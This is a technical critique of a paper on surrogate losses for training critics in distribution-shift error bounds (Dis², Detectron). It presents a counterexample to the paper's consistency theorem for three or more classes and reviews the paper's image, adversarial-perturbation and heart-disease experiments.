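The rationale is symmetry, since the agreement loss pushes $q$ towards 1 and the disagreement loss pushes it towards 0. Neither loss depends on how the critic divides its remaining probability among the other classes. Marchant and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the true objective doesn't depend on which other class the critic predicts.

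They call the loss novel, but it is the simple form of the D-BAT loss, which treats every prediction of $h$ as certain. The general form always reduces to this one in their setting because the reference model supplies only a predicted class. They discuss D-BAT and note that its surrogate has no consistency guarantee, but they don't mention that the formulas are the same.

The match depends on how one reduces many classes to two. Pagliardini and colleagues describe two ways and report that both performed well. The first groups together every class except the reference model's prediction, which gives the formula above. The second, used in their printed algorithm, groups together every class except the critic's own prediction. The loss is then still $-\log(1-q)$ when the critic agrees with $h$, but it is $-\log p$ when the critic predicts another class with probability $p$.

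Unlike the two older losses, the D-BAT loss isn't convex with three or more classes, so training a linear critic on it can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 6 in the paper concerns two gaps. One is the amount by which a critic's surrogate loss exceeds the lowest possible value, and the other is the amount by which its discrepancy falls short of the highest. The theorem states that, for any $S$, $T$ and $\alpha$, there is a concave function $\xi$, continuous at 0 with $\xi(0) = 0$, such that every critic $f$ satisfies

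$$\sup_{f'} d_\alpha(f') - d_\alpha(f) \;\le\; \xi\left(L_\alpha(f) - \inf_{f'} L_\alpha(f')\right).$$

If this were true, any critic with the lowest possible surrogate loss would also have the largest possible discrepancy.

The proof looks at one input at a time. For an input with density ratio $r$, the critic's contribution to the surrogate is proportional to

$$-r\log q - \log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = r/(1+r)$. This value is below 1/2 when $r < 1$, where the critic should disagree with $h$, and above 1/2 when $r > 1$, where it should agree. It remains to show that a critic that makes the wrong choice always has a higher surrogate loss on that input. A general theorem that Tong Zhang proved in 2004 then supplies the function $\xi$.

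When $r > 1$, the wrong choice is to predict a class other than $y$. That class has at least as much probability as $y$, so $q$ is at most 1/2 and the loss is higher.

When $r < 1$, predicting $y$ is the wrong choice. Marchant and colleagues assume that $q$ must then be above 1/2, but with three or more classes, $y$ can be the most likely class with a probability well below 1/2. The mistake is in cases 1 and 3 of their Lemma 19, where $r$ is the inverse of the ratio used here. With $\alpha = 1$, only case 3 matters.

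### A counterexample

The two-input example from the previous section, with three classes, refutes the theorem. The critic should disagree with $h$ on input A, where $r = 0.8$, and agree on input B, where $r = 1.2$.

The surrogate is lowest when $q$ is 0.8/1.8 = 0.444 on A and 1.2/2.2 = 0.545 on B. On B, the critic therefore agrees with $h$. On A, it has 0.556 left to divide between the other two classes, and the surrogate doesn't depend on the division. Here are two critics that divide it differently:

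| Probabilities on A ($y$ first) | Prediction on A | Surrogate loss | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.444, 0.278, 0.278 | Agrees with $h$ | 1.376 | 0 |
| 0.444, 0.500, 0.056 | Disagrees with $h$ | 1.376 | 0.1 |

Both critics have the lowest possible surrogate loss, but the first critic's discrepancy is 0.1 below the largest possible. The theorem would require $0.1 \le \xi(0) = 0$, which is false. According to the lemma, a critic that predicts $y$ on A must have a loss there at least 0.011 above the minimum (before weighting by A's probability), but the first critic's loss is at the minimum.

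In the same calculation, $y$ has probability $r/(1+r)$ at the minimum, and the other classes share the remaining $1/(1+r)$. The critic disagrees with $h$ only if another class gets more than a fraction $r$ of that remainder. An even split gives each of the other classes a fraction of $1/(K-1)$, so the minimum doesn't determine whether the critic disagrees when $r$ is between $1/(K-1)$ and 1. With ten classes, this covers every input that is between 1 and 9 times as common in the target as in the source.

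Ginsberg and colleagues' surrogate also fails in this range. Their disagreement cross-entropy equals the D-BAT loss plus a penalty for splitting probability unevenly among the labels other than $y$. Its best critic therefore gives $y$ the same probability as under the D-BAT loss and splits the rest evenly, so it minimises both surrogates. Marchant and colleagues prove that this critic can miss the largest discrepancy, which contradicts their claim about the new surrogate in the same paper.

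Rosenfeld and Garg warned in 2023 that minimising the D-BAT loss can produce a critic that still mostly agrees with $h$ even though its loss is arbitrarily small. This is nearly true when there are many classes. The leaf classifier has 38 classes, so a critic could agree with $h$ on every photograph and have a loss of only 0.027.

There seems to be no corrected version of the paper and no published reply. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Marchant and colleagues still describe the surrogate as "provably consistent".

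### Where the guarantee holds

With two classes, the critic predicts $y$ when $q$ is above 1/2 and the other class when it is below, so the disputed step is correct. There is also a simpler way to see why the surrogate works in this case. Written out in full, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\left[-\log q(x)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\left[-\log(1-q(x))\right].$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy of a domain classifier, with $q(x)$ as its probability that $x$ came from the source, so training the critic is equivalent to training a domain classifier. The best $q$ is $r/(1+r)$, which is one minus the weight that a perfect domain classifier would supply to ODD.

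The standard theory for two classes then gives an explicit bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between the critic's surrogate loss and its minimum, let $m(x) = p_S(x) + \alpha\,p_T(x)$, and let $q^*(x) = p_S(x)/m(x)$ be the best value of $q$.

1. The excess loss on an input is $m$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities $(q^*, 1-q^*)$ and $(q, 1-q)$.
2. If the critic makes the wrong choice, $q$ and $q^*$ are on opposite sides of 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is then at least $2(q^* - \tfrac12)^2$.
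3. The same mistake lowers the discrepancy by $2m\,|q^* - \tfrac12|$.
4. The total of $m$ over all inputs is $1+\alpha$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sup_{f'} d_\alpha(f') - d_\alpha(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{2(1+\alpha)\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a critic whose loss is within 0.0025 of the minimum has a discrepancy within 0.1 of the maximum.

For a single reference model, the same argument works with any number of classes if one drops the argmax rule and counts a disagreement whenever $q$ is below 1/2, even if $y$ is still the most likely class. Both critics in the table then disagree with $h$ on A, and both have a discrepancy of 0.1.

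This rule amounts to using a slightly different critic, which predicts $y$ if $q$ is at least 1/2 and otherwise predicts the class it considers most likely among the rest. Dis² could use such a critic without changing the sampling term in its bound, because the derivation of that term requires only that each input count as either an agreement or a disagreement. However, the modified critic would have to satisfy the assumption that its discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels.

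### Where training ends up

Training tends to boost the runner-up class, which helps the critic disagree but isn't always enough to make it do so. The critic that splits its remaining probability evenly might seem artificial because of this tendency, and because nothing in the loss favours an even split. The next table shows where training on input A ends from two different sets of starting logits, using very small steps and leaving the critic free to choose any logits for that input.

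| Starting logits ($y$ first) | Final probabilities | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.444, 0.435, 0.120 | Agrees with $h$ |
| 2, 1, −1 | 0.444, 0.513, 0.043 | Disagrees with $h$ |

Both runs reach the same minimum loss. In the first, the runner-up class ends with 78% of the remaining probability, just below the required 80%. In the second, it starts with 88%.

Dis² trains many critics and keeps the best, so it can select those that happened to end on the right side. The flaw in the theorem may therefore harm Dis² less than a method that trains only one critic.

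### Larger discrepancies on image shifts

The experiments don't depend on the proof. They use linear critics and decision trees, for which Bayes consistency would guarantee little anyway.

Marchant and colleagues reran Dis² on 130 combinations of shift and model, and compared the discrepancies of critics trained with the D-BAT loss and with the disagreement logistic loss. The D-BAT loss gave the higher discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. A paired test gave a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

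The error bound also failed less often with the D-BAT loss. For networks with domain-adversarial training, it was too low in 6 cases, compared with 13 with the disagreement logistic loss.

These results are hard to reconcile with Rosenfeld and Garg's own comparison, in which the same formula gave a slightly lower average discrepancy than theirs. Marchant and colleagues don't discuss the conflict. The choice of measure may explain part of it, because a loss can give a slightly higher discrepancy in most cases and still have a lower average if it gives a much lower one in the rest.

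Numerical precision is another possible cause. When $q$ is extremely close to 1, a computer may round $1-q$ to zero, which makes the loss infinite. Marchant and colleagues avoided this by working with logarithms throughout.

### Looser bounds on the error

In a second set of experiments, Marchant and colleagues trained new networks in the ordinary way on labelled source data and compared all three losses on 17 pairs of source and target. For four of these pairs, the table shows the true target error and the Dis² bound with each loss, in per cent. The last row gives the averages over all 17.

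| Shift | True error | Disagreement cross-entropy | Disagreement logistic | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, product images to real photographs | 24.6 | 47.4 | 97.4 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 with altered contrast | 33.0 | 48.1 | 94.2 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial frost | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 | 56.7 |
| Entity-13 (one of the BREEDS datasets) | 46.5 | 34.7 | 48.4 | 44.2 |
| Average of 17 pairs | 38.7 | 46.7 | 71.1 | 80.1 |

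The D-BAT loss gave the largest discrepancy on 15 of the 17 pairs, but this made most of its bounds less informative. Its bound was 100% on 7 pairs, compared with 3 for the disagreement logistic loss. Marchant and colleagues' claim that their surrogate gives more accurate estimates refers to the largest discrepancy a critic can reach, not to the error.

These two goals can be far apart, as they are on OfficeHome. With the D-BAT loss, the critic reached a discrepancy of 0.863 on the real photographs, so someone could tell product images from real photographs with 93% accuracy by checking whether the critic agreed with $h$. A better loss only makes the bound looser, so a useful bound here would require a smaller hypothesis class.

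On Entity-13, the D-BAT loss did worse than the disagreement logistic loss in both respects. Its discrepancy was smaller, and its bound was 2.3 points below the true error, while the bound from the disagreement logistic loss was valid. Marchant and colleagues write that their surrogate had the fewest violations in these experiments, whether or not they attacked the data. Without an attack, however, they report one violation for the D-BAT loss and none for the disagreement logistic loss.

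One case is weak evidence, and they caution against comparing individual pairs because they computed each bound only once. Disagreement cross-entropy was clearly the least safe of the three, with bounds that were too low on 5 of the 17 pairs.

### Target images altered to defeat the bound

The same networks served for the stress test, in which an attacker tries to push the true error above the bound. The attacker knows the correct labels and can alter a fraction of the target images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. Each of 20 rounds has two steps:

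1. Alter the held-out target images so that $h$ moves away from the correct label while the critic moves towards agreement with $h$.
2. Alter the target images used to train the critic in the same way, then train the critic a little further on them.

The attack worked because it raised the error much faster than the bound. On Entity-30, another BREEDS dataset, altering half the images raised the true error from 64.8% to 81.2%. The D-BAT bound fell only slightly, from 71.8% to 70.5%, and the disagreement logistic bound fell from 71.5% to 61.9%, so both ended up below the true error.

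The D-BAT loss performed better overall. With half the images altered, it gave the largest discrepancy of the three losses in every case. On pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the attack raised the true error from 32.0% to 48.9%. The D-BAT bound of 65.3% was still valid, but the disagreement logistic bound of 43.9% was below the true error.

Some of this robustness comes from starting with looser bounds. A bound of 100% can't fail under any attack. Before the attack, the D-BAT bound on the pixelated images was 45 points above the true error, compared with 16 for the disagreement logistic loss.

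### Detecting a shift in heart patients

The last experiment used Detectron on the heart disease data. Because the D-BAT loss and disagreement cross-entropy differ only when there are three or more classes, Marchant and colleagues used the original five levels of severity instead of a yes-or-no label. They repeated the test 500 times for each batch size and measured the AUC, which is the probability that the test rates a shifted batch as more likely to be shifted than an unshifted one.

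| Patients per batch | Disagreement cross-entropy | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap at any batch size. The improvement in AUC is also more clearly useful than a larger discrepancy in Dis², because a loss that increased disagreement equally on shifted and unshifted batches wouldn't raise it.

The counterexample rules out consistency as a general explanation for the improvement, although Marchant and colleagues attribute it to that. A more likely explanation is that the D-BAT loss does not penalize the critic for concentrating its probability on a single alternative class. The two losses have the same gradient when the critic assigns equal probability to all classes other than $y$. Once one alternative is ahead, disagreement cross-entropy pulls the critic back towards an even split, which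 makes it harder for that alternative to overtake $y$.

The training procedure may also have contributed. The critics were sets of decision trees built with XGBoost, which sets its step size by dividing the gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature. The D-BAT loss isn't convex, so its true curvature can be negative. At logits of (2, 1, 0), for example, the second derivative for the runner-up class is −0.012. Marchant and colleagues replaced it with a positive value, $2p_c q$ for each class $c$ other than $y$, while the value for disagreement cross-entropy was $2p_c(1-p_c)$. The D-BAT value is never the larger of the two, so the D-BAT critics could take longer steps even where the gradients were the same.

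### Older losses with a corrected weight

Marchant and colleagues don't report retuning the weights of the older losses. Poorly tuned weights are the obvious alternative explanation for their results, because both older losses effectively set the target weight too low. Correcting this for OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, would require multiplying the disagreement logistic loss by 1.97 and disagreement cross-entropy by 64. For the five-class heart data, the multipliers would be 1.6 and 4.

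Rosenfeld and Garg's experience suggests that such changes matter in practice. With ten classes, the scaling factors in their original formula give the disagreement loss a relative weight of 3.3. They found that dropping the $\log K$ factor, which reduces this weight to 1.4, often gave a higher discrepancy. The correct multiplier, 1.8, lies between the two.

A fair test would train critics with all three losses over the same range of weights, choose the best weight for each loss on one part of the held-out data, and measure the discrepancy on the rest. If the older losses did as well as the new one, people could use a convex surrogate that, with the right multiplier, is also Bayes consistent under the argmax rule.
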